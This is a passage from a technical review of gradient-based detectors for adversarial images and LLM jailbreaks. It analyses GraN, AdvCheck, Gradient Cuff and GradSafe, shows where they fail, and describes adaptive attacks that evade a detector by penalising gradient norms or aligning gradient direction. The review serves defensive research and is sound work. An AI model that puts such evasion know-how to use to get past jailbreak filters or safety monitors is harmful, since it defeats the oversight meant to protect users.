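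Part of this contrast may come from the size of the changes. A flip or a crop alters the pixels far more than an attack does, and a ratio over a large change averages steep and flat stretches. An attack's direction is also chosen for the largest possible effect, whereas random noise is almost at right angles to the gradient. The high amplification could therefore reflect how the attack changed the image, even if the network is no steeper at the adversarial image than at the clean one.

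A detector can't measure this amplification directly, because it doesn't have the clean original. Yun and colleagues replace it with two scores that they fit to clean data alone:

- Recovery testing uses small networks that reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The score depends on both the average error and how strongly the errors are concentrated in a few layers.
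- Logit-layer testing applies a few learned transformations to the image and divides the change in the output by the change in the activations. It also gives more weight to uncertain predictions, so it partly measures confidence.

Neither score requires a gradient at test time, though the second resembles an estimate of a slope from two points. The table gives their AUCs for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10:

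| Attack | Recovery testing | Logit-layer testing |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| PGD | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.99% | 97.1% |
| AutoAttack | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| Square attack | 85.4% | 97.5% |

The full detector converts the two scores to a common scale, squares them and adds the results, so an unusually low score counts against an image as much as an unusually high one. This raised the AUC to 96.0% for the Square attack, which changes square patches at random and uses no gradients, but testing the logit layer alone still gave a higher AUC. On ImageNet with a DenseNet-121, the full detector's AUC was 99.99% for PGD but 91.2% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

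The extra components have 2.59 million parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the classifier. Yun and colleagues also checked a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate on images they had not used for calibration, and the actual rate was 5.6%.

A detector can also combine the margin with the slope. If no logit difference has a gradient norm above K along the attack's path, the inequality between the margins and the gradient implies that an adversarial input within a budget ε has a margin of at most Kε. A detector that flags every input with a margin of Kε or less will therefore miss no such attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build on this principle in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, and estimate the slope by comparing the input with a single perturbed copy. Under further conditions, they can also prove that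 their detector will catch some attacks.

On ImageNet with the transformer ViT-B/16, their detector flagged every attack and 3.6% of clean images. A²D, a detector that measures how much an attack must change an image to flip its label, flagged 89.5% of attacks and 11.2% of clean images. The L2 budget in this test was only 0.1. If the image has the usual 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, spreading that budget evenly would change each value by less than a tenth of one colour level.

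Detection is much harder with larger budgets, because the detector has to flag every image whose margin is below a higher limit. If the slope is 26 and the budget is 0.5, the limit is 13, and many clean images have smaller margins. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, one version of the detector flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

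## Can the gradient tell an attack from an ordinary mistake?

Most tests of gradient-based detectors compare attacks with inputs that the network classifies correctly. A detector can pass such a test by recognizing wrong predictions of any kind, even if it can't tell attacks from natural inputs that the network misclassifies (natural errors). Papers on these detectors often treat these two tasks as one. There is good evidence that the size of the gradient helps detect wrong predictions, but very little that it helps distinguish attacks from natural errors.

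### GraN and AdvCheck on natural errors

Lust and Condurache tested GraN on two kinds of error that involve no attacker. In one test, the detector had to separate natural errors from correctly classified images. In the other, they added enough Gaussian noise to make the network misclassify half of the images, and the detector had to separate these from the noisy images that the network still got right. The table gives the AUC in percent, with the activation-based detector LID for comparison:

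| Data | Natural errors: GraN | Natural errors: LID | Noisy images: GraN | Noisy images: LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.3 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 81.7 |
| SVHN | 91.9 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 80.8 |

Both groups of images in the noise test were noisy, so GraN can't have passed it just by detecting noise. The MNIST result for natural errors is rather uncertain because it is based on only about 62 errors. The network misclassified 3.1% of the 10,000 test images, and Lust and Condurache kept a fifth of these for testing. On CIFAR-10, GraN detected natural errors less well than it detected any attack except BIM-A.

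None of these tests directly compares attacks with natural errors. Lust and Condurache also fitted GraN to each kind of error separately, so their results don't show whether a version fitted to one attack would also flag natural errors. This is consistent with their aim of detecting wrong predictions whatever the cause.

Chen and colleagues tested AdvCheck on a VGG19 for CIFAR-10, using 500 training images that the network misclassified and 500 misclassified images with simulated weather. AdvCheck flagged up to 97% of them, compared with about 70% on average for the other detectors. The weather images came from DeepXplore, which searches for changes that make a network err, so they may resemble attacks more than photographs taken in real fog or rain would.

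Chen and colleagues present the 97% as an additional strength of an attack detector. But they also plot the layer gradients of both kinds of natural error next to those of FGSM, PGD and the pointwise attack, and describe them as similar. If the gradients are similar, AdvCheck has little basis for distinguishing attacks from natural errors. It also isn't trained to distinguish them, because its two training labels are "benign" and "misclassified".

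### Natural errors also lie near the boundary

The overlap probably occurs because many natural errors are close to the decision boundary. A network may classify a blurry photograph of a cat as a dog with 70% confidence. A minimum-distance attack can alter a clear photograph of a cat until the network also predicts "dog" with 70% confidence. With two classes and an equally steep margin, the confidence gradient is the same for both images, and far larger than for a confidently classified clean image. Other natural errors are confident, so softmax saturation makes their gradients small and a gradient threshold misses them, as it misses high-confidence attacks.

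Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured closeness to the boundary more directly in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. They used the robustness radius, the largest L∞ distance within which no perturbation changes the prediction. The radius is at least the margin divided by the local gradient bound, so a small radius means the margin is small, the network is steep, or both.

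Liu and colleagues found the radius by searching for the largest distance within which a program could prove that the prediction stays constant. On a network with about 100 neurons, an exact check took 11 seconds on average. For larger networks, they used a faster check that can fail to prove the prediction is constant even when it is, so the radii may be too small.

They compared correctly classified inputs with natural errors and with three attacks: FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, a minimum-distance attack that sees only the predicted label. The table shows the percentage of inputs with a radius below each threshold, for 100 inputs of each kind and a convolutional network on MNIST:

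| Threshold | Clean | Natural errors | FGSM (budget 0.1) | Carlini-Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0% | 14% | 17% | 48% | 91% |
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.010 makes a good error detector, because it rejects most errors of every kind and few clean inputs. A threshold of 0.002 separates HopSkipJump examples from most natural errors, because the attack stops much closer to the boundary than natural errors usually are. But FGSM examples fall below 0.002 about as often as natural errors do, and an attacker could presumably stay above this threshold by moving slightly further past the boundary.

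On CIFAR-10, the order was partly reversed. In a network with 73.7% accuracy, the average radius was 0.0017 for clean inputs, 0.0009 for natural errors and 0.0017 for FGSM examples with a budget of 0.1. These averages come from only ten inputs each, but in a larger sample of 100, the radius also hardly distinguished FGSM examples from clean inputs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy. Another possible reason is that FGSM examples can land well beyond the decision boundary. In this case, a threshold on the radius would catch more natural errors than attacks.

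### Does the gradient add anything to confidence?

If natural errors have large gradients mainly because the network gives them low confidence, a confidence threshold might detect them just as well, without a backward pass. Neither Lust and Condurache nor Chen and colleagues compare their detector with confidence alone, but others have compared gradient scores with it.

Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and tested each on 200,000 images. They computed the weight gradient of the loss for the predicted class and used its norm to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The AUC was 97.77% for the L1 norm and 97.78% for the L2 norm, compared with 97.82% for plain confidence.

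The last layer shows why the results are so close. If a is the list of activations that feed it and p is the confidence, the L1 norm of its weight gradient is exactly

2(1 − p) · ‖a‖₁.

The gradient norm in this layer is therefore a measure of how unconfident the network is, multiplied by the total size of the activations. Lust and Condurache similarly note that in GraN, backpropagation starts from the difference between the network's output and the predicted class, so a large difference increases the gradient in every layer.

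The gradients of earlier layers could still contain information that confidence lacks. Oberdiek and colleagues tested this by combining the gradients of all layers with the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. The best combination reached 97.79% on natural errors, no improvement on confidence. The combinations were more useful for images of letters, which the networks had never seen in training. The best one separated these from correctly classified digits with an AUC of 89.3%, compared with 87.6% for confidence and 88.4% for entropy alone.

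In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have wrongly credited gradients for the success of gradient-based methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They propose a method without gradients that detects these inputs better and with less computation.

Results on larger networks are less favourable to existing gradient scores. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*, ranked 50,000 ImageNet images by how far each score trusted the prediction, and measured the area under a curve of accuracy against rank. Two earlier gradient scores, GradNorm and Purview, did worse than softmax confidence on all 14 networks. A new score, GradTrust, did better than confidence on all 14. The table gives the area for two of the networks, where higher is better:

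| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| Gap between the two top classes | 85.7 | 88.7 |
| GradNorm | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Purview | 71.7 | 78.0 |
| GradTrust | 92.2 | 87.8 |

The gap between the two top classes, which needs no gradient, did better than GradTrust on five of the newer networks, including ViT-B/16.

GradTrust may not depend on gradient information at all. It computes the last layer's weight gradient for a loss that would push the network towards the ten likeliest classes other than its prediction. The part of this gradient that belongs to class i is proportional to

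(zᵢ − tᵢ) · a,

where zᵢ is the logit and tᵢ is 1 for those ten classes and 0 for the rest. The score is a ratio between the variances of these parts. Since each part is the same list a multiplied by a different number, a cancels out and only the logits remain. This calculation isn't in the paper, but if the code follows the published definition, one could compute GradTrust from the network's ordinary output. Its advantage over confidence would then come from a better use of the logits.

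Softmax confidence is also hard to beat with other methods. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared scores from four research fields on errors caused by image corruption, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. Softmax confidence was the best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced score consistently outperformed it across a range of medical data sets. These benchmarks are only indirect evidence about gradients, but they show that the baseline GraN and AdvCheck left out is a strong one.

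However, low confidence does not reveal attacks that make the model give wrong answers with high confidence. A gradient-based detector might therefore be worth using in a system that faces attackers, even if it is no better than confidence at detecting natural errors.

### Attempts to separate attacks from natural errors

A few researchers have looked for a difference between the two kinds of error. They used features other than the size of the gradient.

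Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, flipped each image horizontally and measured how much the network's probabilities changed. The change was usually small for correctly classified images, larger for natural errors and larger still for attacks. They tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images with the Carlini-Wagner attack and describe the separation between attacks and natural errors as fairly good. They show it in a histogram and give no error rates.

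A plausible reason for the difference is that an attack fits its perturbation to the exact position of each pixel, so flipping the image can disrupt the perturbation so that the network no longer predicts the wrong class. A natural error comes from the content of the photograph, which is still there after the flip. But the histogram covers only attacks targeting a randomly chosen wrong class, often one quite unlike the true class. An attack that makes the network mistake one breed of dog for a similar breed might look more like a natural error, because the wrong class would still be plausible after the flip.

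Bahat and colleagues suggest that a system could use the flip test to reject attacks, then pass the remaining images to a detector trained to find natural errors from the logits of several transformed copies of each image. On ImageNet, this detector separated right from wrong predictions with an AUC of 87.5%, compared with 84.2% for the network's confidence. They warn that an attacker might make the detector reject images that the network classifies correctly.

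Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020) state in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* that existing error detectors can't tell natural errors from attacks. Their detector, RED, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar examples and reports a variance, which grows when it has no similar examples. RED compares both the input and the network's output probabilities with those of the training data. Its average score separates right predictions from wrong ones, while a high variance is meant to indicate an attack or an unfamiliar input.

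Qiu and Miikkulainen simulated attacks by copying training inputs that the network had classified correctly and assigning each a wrong class with a probability of 100%. On 122 of 125 small data sets, the variance detected these examples significantly better than confidence did. Confidence can't detect them by construction, whereas RED was trained on the same inputs with different outputs. The test shows that RED can detect this contradiction, but it's unclear how well it would detect real perturbations, especially those that leave the network only moderately confident.

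A network's features have the same limitation as its gradient. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) models the distribution of the features that a network computes for its training data. Attacks, unfamiliar inputs and natural errors all tend to have features that are improbable under this model, so a low probability indicates a problem but not which of the three it is.

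### How many alarms would be attacks?

Attacks are probably much rarer than natural errors in most systems, which makes the overlap a serious practical problem. Suppose that a classifier receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks and 50,000 are natural errors. The detector flags 97% of both, the highest rate that Chen and colleagues report for natural errors, and 1% of clean inputs:

| Kind of input | Number | Flagged |
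|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 97 |
| Natural errors | 50,000 | 48,500 |
| Clean inputs | 949,900 | 9,499 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,096 |

Only about one alarm in 600 is an attack. Reducing the false positive rate would hardly help, because even a detector that never flagged a clean input would still flag 500 natural errors for every attack it caught. A test that leaves out natural errors would not show this, because it would count only 9,596 alarms.

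A very strict threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If a detector flagged every input with a robustness radius below 0.002, then at the rates Liu and colleagues measured, it would raise 91 alarms for 100 HopSkipJump attacks but about 7,000 for natural errors.

An operator could pass every alarm to another classifier that looks for signs of an attack, such as the response to a flip. Even if this classifier kept 99% of the attacks and discarded 99% of everything else, only 96 of the roughly 676 remaining alarms, or one in seven, would be attacks.

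The same detector looks much better if the goal is to catch every wrong prediction. About 84% of its 58,096 alarms are real errors, and the error rate falls from 5% to 0.16% among the inputs it doesn't flag. These figures are the relevant ones when someone can act safely on an alarm without knowing its cause. A doctor can examine a flagged scan, and a driver-assistance system can slow down or rely on another sensor. Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers should judge detectors by how well they catch errors, whatever their cause, whenever the purpose is to prevent undetected ones.

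The cause matters when the response depends on it. In this example, an operator who blocked the sender of every flagged input would block almost only innocent users. For repairs, Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest retraining the classifier if the errors are natural, and filtering or preprocessing the inputs if the errors come from attacks.

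## Does a similar signal appear in language models?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Two detectors from 2024, Gradient Cuff and GradSafe, use gradients to recognize jailbreaks. Both did well in their developers' own tests, but results on newer models are mixed. The detectors' signals also need a different explanation from the one for images.

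### Gradient Cuff and the refusal loss

An image classifier has a margin to differentiate, whereas a chat model produces text. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, therefore define a refusal loss,

φ(x) = 1 − p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the model refuses the prompt x. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The detector samples ten replies and counts as refusals those that contain a phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". Three refusals in ten give an estimate f(x) of 0.7.

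Counting phrases has no derivative, so the detector estimates the gradient from nearby points. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding. The detector draws a random vector u with normally distributed entries, adds 0.02u to the embedding of every token, and samples ten replies to this perturbed prompt. It does this for ten random vectors and computes

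g = (1/10) Σᵢ [f(x + 0.02uᵢ) − f(x)]/0.02 · uᵢ.

The published formula leaves out the factor 1/10, but the reported norms suggest that the code includes it. The detector then applies two rules:

1. If f(x) is below 0.5, meaning that the model refused more than half of the time, it rejects the prompt.
2. Otherwise, it rejects the prompt if the norm of g is above a threshold, which Hu and colleagues set on harmless prompts for a total false positive rate of at most 5%.

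The full procedure takes 110 replies per prompt. Hu and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful instructions, each disguised by six attack methods, and on 100 harmless prompts from a public site where people compare chat models:

| Model | Jailbreaks stopped, rule 1 only | Jailbreaks stopped, both rules | Harmless prompts stopped, rule 1 only | Harmless prompts stopped, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
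| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 69.8% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 29.6% | 74.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% |

These figures include prompts that passed the detector but that the model then refused. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the jailbreaks without a detector, so the gradient rule accounted for most of the jailbreaks stopped on that model. SmoothLLM, a defence that garbles characters in copies of the prompt and compares the replies, stopped 76.3% of jailbreaks on LLaMA-2 and 41.3% on Vicuna with the same number of copies.

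### Slope or fragility?

Hu and colleagues also report gradient norms for GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of tokens to the request. On LLaMA-2, the median and 75th percentile were both 1013.24, which is about the largest value the estimate can take. If the model answers the original prompt every time and refuses every perturbed copy, each difference in the formula is −1. With ten perturbations and 4,096 numbers per embedding, the norm is then about √(4096/10)/0.02, or 1,012. At least half of these prompts therefore seem to have gone from never being refused to being refused every time under all ten perturbations. The paper does not include this calculation.

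A slope would look different, because random steps on it go up about as often as down. The refusal loss can't exceed 1, so a prompt that the model never refuses is at a maximum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. The gradient estimate is still large because the steps are long enough to leave the region where the attack works. Gradient Cuff therefore has more in common with GraN, which checks whether slightly blurring an image changes its predicted class, than with a local gradient.

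Sampling noise can also inflate the estimate. The norm is roughly 1,012 times the typical change in the refusal rate. Suppose the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and perturbing the prompt makes no difference. Two samples of ten replies will typically differ by about 20 percentage points, which gives a norm of about 207. The threshold on Vicuna was 131, so the detector would often reject this prompt even though its refusal loss is flat. On LLaMA-2, noise alone would rarely exceed the threshold of 429. The noise is greatest when the refusal rate is near 50%, so the gradient rule partly detects uncertainty, as a threshold on the confidence gradient does for images.

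### GradSafe and the direction of weight gradients

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the direction of a gradient instead of its size. The detector pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss for that reply with respect to the model's weights. This gradient describes how to change the weights to make "Sure" more or less likely. Xie and colleagues expected it to point in a similar direction for all unsafe prompts, at least for some of the weights, and in a different direction for safe ones.

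GradSafe searches for those weights in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat using only two unsafe and two safe prompts. It cuts the gradient matrices into rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices in all, and averages the two unsafe gradients in each slice to get a reference. It keeps a slice if the average cosine with the reference is more than 1 higher for the unsafe prompts than for the safe ones. A cosine can't exceed 1, so in these slices the safe gradients must on average point away from the reference. About 200,000 slices qualify. A new prompt's score is the average cosine between its gradient and the reference over these slices, and GradSafe flags prompts that score above 0.25.

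XSTest, one of the two test sets, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones designed to reveal whether a model mistakes safe prompts for unsafe ones. GradSafe flagged 95% of the unsafe prompts, and its precision of 85.6% implies that it also flagged about 32 of the safe ones, or 13%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, it flagged 66.7% of the unsafe prompts, and about a quarter of the prompts it flagged were safe. Llama Guard, a version of LLaMA-2 fine-tuned to recognize unsafe text, flagged 82.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 39.6% of those in ToxicChat.

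The signal depends on the model's safety training. The area under the precision-recall curve for XSTest fell from 0.936 on LLaMA-2 with safety training to 0.574 on the version without it, when random scores would give about 0.44. Xie and colleagues suggest that a gradient towards answering "Sure" to an unsafe prompt works against the safety training, and so affects the same weights in the same way each time. But the reply "I'm sorry" worked almost as well (0.914), even though learning to give that reply to unsafe prompts wouldn't undo safety training.

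A simplified model with only these two replies can explain both results. Let p be the probability of "Sure" and m its logit minus the logit of "I'm sorry". The loss gradient is −(1 − p)∇m for "Sure" and p∇m for "I'm sorry". These point in opposite directions, so the cosine between two prompts' gradients is the same whichever reply the detector uses. The detector depends on the direction of ∇m, which describes how the weights affect the choice between answering and refusing. With the reply "I", which can begin either an answer or a refusal, the area was only 0.687.

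*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) gives a possible reason for the false alarms. The paper compares the weight gradients for 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 200 harmless prompts paired with the same refusals, and the same harmless prompts paired with helpful replies. The gradients were most concentrated in a few shared directions in the first group and least in the third. Because the first two groups use the same refusals, the difference between them must come from the prompts, which is what a detector needs. But pairing the harmless prompts with refusals instead of helpful replies also increased the concentration, so part of the shared direction appears with harmless prompts too. This evidence is indirect because GradSafe uses "Sure" instead of a refusal.

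### Where the analogy with images fails

The inequality between the margin and the gradient concerns a clean input with an adversarial example a short distance away. A jailbreak is a disguised harmful request rather than a slightly altered harmless prompt, and the harmless prompts in these tests are about unrelated things. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tracked which other prompts each prompt was close to through the layers of four language models. Harmless prompts stayed near other harmless ones throughout, while jailbreaks started near openly malicious prompts and moved towards harmless ones only in later layers.

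The undisguised request, which the model refuses, is the better counterpart of the clean image. If an attack changed only a few tokens, the refusal probability would have to fall over a short distance, and the inequality would imply a steep point somewhere near the jailbreak. However, of the six attacks that Hu and colleagues used, only GCG keeps the original request and adds to it. The others rewrite, translate or encode the request, so the distance can be large, and the inequality then guarantees little steepness.

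The fragility of jailbreak prompts is a more plausible explanation for Gradient Cuff's signal. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, argue that jailbreaks are inherently fragile. Their method disrupts a prompt's embeddings to reactivate the model's own safeguards. Fragility fits the GCG results, since a string optimized token by token is likely to stop working when every embedding changes.

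It is less clear why an encoded request should be fragile. On both Vicuna and Qwen2-7B, Gradient Cuff stopped every jailbreak written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The perturbation may make the code unreadable to the model. A reply such as "I'm sorry, I don't understand" would count as a refusal, so the detector would reject harmless encoded requests as readily as harmful ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) likewise argues that Llama-3.1-8B's 99% refusal rate on encoded harmful prompts could mean that the model recognized the harm or that it refused anything in code, and that only encoded harmless prompts can show which is true. The harmless prompts Hu and colleagues used to test Gradient Cuff were ordinary, unencoded instructions, so their results don't settle the question.

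### Newer models, costs and false alarms

Two benchmarks tested both detectors on Llama-3-8B. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, used nine attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, used six attacks and added newer models from the Qwen family:

| Measurement | Benchmark | Gradient Cuff | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks not flagged, Llama-3-8B | Wang and colleagues | 26.9% | 64.0% |
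| Jailbreaks that got a harmful answer, Llama-3-8B (23.7% with no detector) | Wang and colleagues | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| Added time per prompt, Llama-3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 39.8 s | 3.2 s |
| Added memory, Llama-3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 1.8 GB | 50.6 GB |
| Jailbreaks not flagged, Qwen2.5-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 50.3% | ran out of memory |
| Jailbreaks not flagged, Qwen3.5-9B | Zhang and colleagues | 100% | ran out of memory |

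GradSafe hardly reduced the number of harmful answers, because most of the jailbreaks it flagged would have failed anyway. Gradient Cuff did better but was very slow. Without a detector, Llama-3-8B takes 0.86 seconds to reply. Hu and colleagues had reported a total of only 4.6 seconds for Gradient Cuff on Vicuna, but they generated many replies at once.

The benchmarks give similar results for most attacks but not for ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several messages. Wang and colleagues found that Gradient Cuff missed 64.8% of these jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B, while Zhang and colleagues found that it missed 0.3%, so the result evidently depends on details of the set-up.

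The complete failure on Qwen3.5-9B is odd, because that model gave harmful answers to only about 0.1% of the jailbreaks. If it refused most of them, the first rule should have rejected them without needing the gradient. This may be because Qwen3.5 refuses in phrases that are not on Gradient Cuff's list. The estimated refusal loss would then be 1 for every copy of every prompt, and the estimated gradient would be zero.

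The phrase list can also cause false alarms, since a sympathetic reply that begins "I'm sorry to hear that" counts as a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that Gradient Cuff flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions, the highest rate of the 13 detector versions they tested. Their normalized scores imply false positive rates of at least 10% for Gradient Cuff and 3% for GradSafe on harmless prompts that look toxic.

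GradSafe's false alarms were far more frequent in real conversations. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied it to every run of three user messages on Llama-3.1-8B and gave each conversation its highest score. They compared 537 jailbreak conversations written by people with two sets of harmless ones:

| Harmless conversations | AUC | False positive rate at the same threshold |
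|---|---|---|
| 183 written by a language model, on topics such as cooking and travel | 98.4% | 8.7% |
| 2,000 real ones from the chat log collection WildChat | 76.1% | 90.9% |

The real conversations were longer, which gave them more chances of a high score. This can't be the main reason for the difference, because the false positive rate still rose from 15.3% to 90.7% when GradSafe gave all of a conversation's user messages a single combined score. Some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak text, so a few of the alarms may have been justified. Others included role-play, technical instructions or sensitive subjects, which can resemble attacks.

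On Llama-3.1-8B, GradSafe worked best when it scored each message separately, with an AUC of 81.0%, but it still caught only 51% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 10%. It did no better than chance on one family of automated attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUC was between 55% and 59% in every setting, even though Sheta and colleagues had built a new reference for that model.

Several later detectors are meant to improve on GradSafe. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a prompt's gradients with both safe and unsafe references and ignores their sign, which lets it use more of the weights. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) describes GradSafe's threshold as brittle, adds "Sorry" as a second reply and reports far fewer false positives. In the simplified model with two replies, the second gradient would add no new direction,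 so any gain must come from the many other replies a real model can give. Wang and colleagues describe Token Highlighter, which uses gradient norms to find the individual tokens that push the model towards agreeing. It took 28 seconds per prompt on Llama-3-8B in Zhang and colleagues' tests and, like Gradient Cuff, flagged nothing on Qwen3.5-9B.

Sheta and colleagues tried three fixes of their own, all of which made detection worse: subtracting the score of the surrounding conversation, removing gradient directions typical of harmless conversations, and building the reference from whole conversations instead of single prompts.

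## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

Most of the detection rates so far were measured on attacks designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is final, using everything known about the defence and staying within the agreed limits on changes to the input.

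Three gradient-based detectors have been tested by their own developers against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector. One detector missed most of the attacks. Another failed on colour photographs but not on handwritten digits. The third, AdvCheck, caught 82% to 96% of attacks, but the test used a weak attack method.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

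In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner attacked one of them by minimizing

‖δ‖² + c · (ℓ_class + ℓ_detect).

The term ℓ_class is positive until the network predicts the class that the attacker wants, and ℓ_detect is positive until the detector accepts the input. For a detector that flags gradient norms above 2.45, ℓ_detect could be the norm minus 2.45, or zero if the norm is lower. The constant c sets how heavily these two goals are weighted relative to keeping the perturbation small. An attacker with a fixed budget ε can drop the term for perturbation size and search only within the budget.

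Gradient-based detectors can make this search harder without adding much security. In a ReLU network, the margin's gradient is constant wherever the same neurons are on, so a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the gradient's norm, and the attack gets no information about which way to go. This is a form of gradient masking, and an attacker can get around it by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation while computing the attack. The gradient of the confidence doesn't have this problem, because an attacker can shrink it by making the wrong prediction more confident.

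### Penalizing the gradient norm

Finlay and colleagues added the squared norm of the loss gradient to the objective of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the attack had to keep the gradient small while changing the predicted class. Their threshold detector had caught 96% to 100% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 but caught only 22% of these modified attacks. The median L2 length of the perturbation rose to 0.81, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.31 for PGD.

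An attacker could probably do better. The attack penalizes the gradient of the loss, but the detector measures the gradients of the class probabilities, so the attack didn't optimize the score the detector uses. The penalty also keeps pushing the gradient down after it has passed the threshold, which may make the perturbation longer than necessary.

The earlier two-class example gives a rough idea of the perturbation length an attacker might need. Its margin falls at a slope of 26 and reaches zero at a distance of 0.31. Going another 0.08 raises the wrong class's confidence to 89%, where the gradient is back below the threshold. A perturbation of length 0.39 would therefore escape detection, even if the attack included no penalty on the gradient. Real networks are not this simple, but a successful attack only gives an upper limit on the length an attacker needs.

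The added length is itself a defence only if something limits the size of the attacker's perturbations. With an L2 budget of 0.5, more than half of the evasive perturbations would be too long. Finlay and colleagues set no budget, so they don't report how many of the shorter ones escaped detection.

Often the attacker's only limit is that a person should not notice the change. A perturbation of length 0.81, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 3.7 colour levels, less than half the usual limit of eight. Carlini and Wagner describe perturbations of length 1.1 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. The added length would therefore do little to make a person more likely to notice the attack.

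Training can also force attackers to make larger changes. When Finlay and colleagues trained a network with a stronger penalty on its gradients, the median attack distance rose from 0.31 to 0.48, and the error rate on clean images rose from 4.1% to 5.4%. The detector seems to add more distance while wrongly rejecting 6% of clean images, but that comparison depends on the figure of 0.81, which a better attack might reduce.

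### Evading a detector that also checks direction

Dhaliwal and Shintre gave the attacker full knowledge of a simplified version of their detector, which had one threshold for the norm of the weight gradient and another for the gradient's highest cosine similarity with that of any training image. The attacker tried to make the norm small and to align the gradient with that of a chosen training image.

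In the one-phase attack, these goals were part of the Carlini-Wagner objective from the start. The two-phase attacks first fooled the classifier with an ordinary attack, then adjusted the result to get past the detector while keeping the wrong prediction. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbation before and after the attacker took the detector into account, and the detector's AUC against the adaptive version:

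| Attack | MNIST: length | MNIST: AUC | Two CIFAR-10 classes: length | Two CIFAR-10 classes: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, one phase | 3.64 → 6.17 | 93.1% | 2.01 → 5.47 | 56.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, two phases | 3.64 → 4.13 | 96.4% | 2.01 → 4.47 | 56.5% |
| FGSM, two phases | 5.74 → 9.79 | 96.4% | 5.43 → 5.61 | 51.0% |
| BIM-A, two phases | 2.49 → 10.85 | 96.4% | 1.32 → 5.16 | 59.0% |
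| BIM-B, two phases | 4.62 → 10.99 | 87.5% | 4.42 → 4.61 | 50.0% |

On the CIFAR-10 classes, the detector did little better than chance. BIM-B and FGSM needed perturbations only 3% to 4% larger to evade it. These attacks seldom increased the gradient norm in the first place, so the attacker mainly had to correct the direction.

Dhaliwal and Shintre suggest that the detector failed on CIFAR-10 because it compared each image with too few training images and because the photographs are so varied. They take the MNIST result as evidence that detectors of this kind can resist an informed attacker.

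The length of the MNIST perturbations makes this doubtful. A length of 10.99 corresponds to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two most similar MNIST training images of different digits are only 2.4 apart, judging by figures from Finlay and colleagues. With such large changes, an attacker could turn at least some images into genuine pictures of another digit, which the detector should accept. The high AUC may therefore be partly due to the attack searching poorly.

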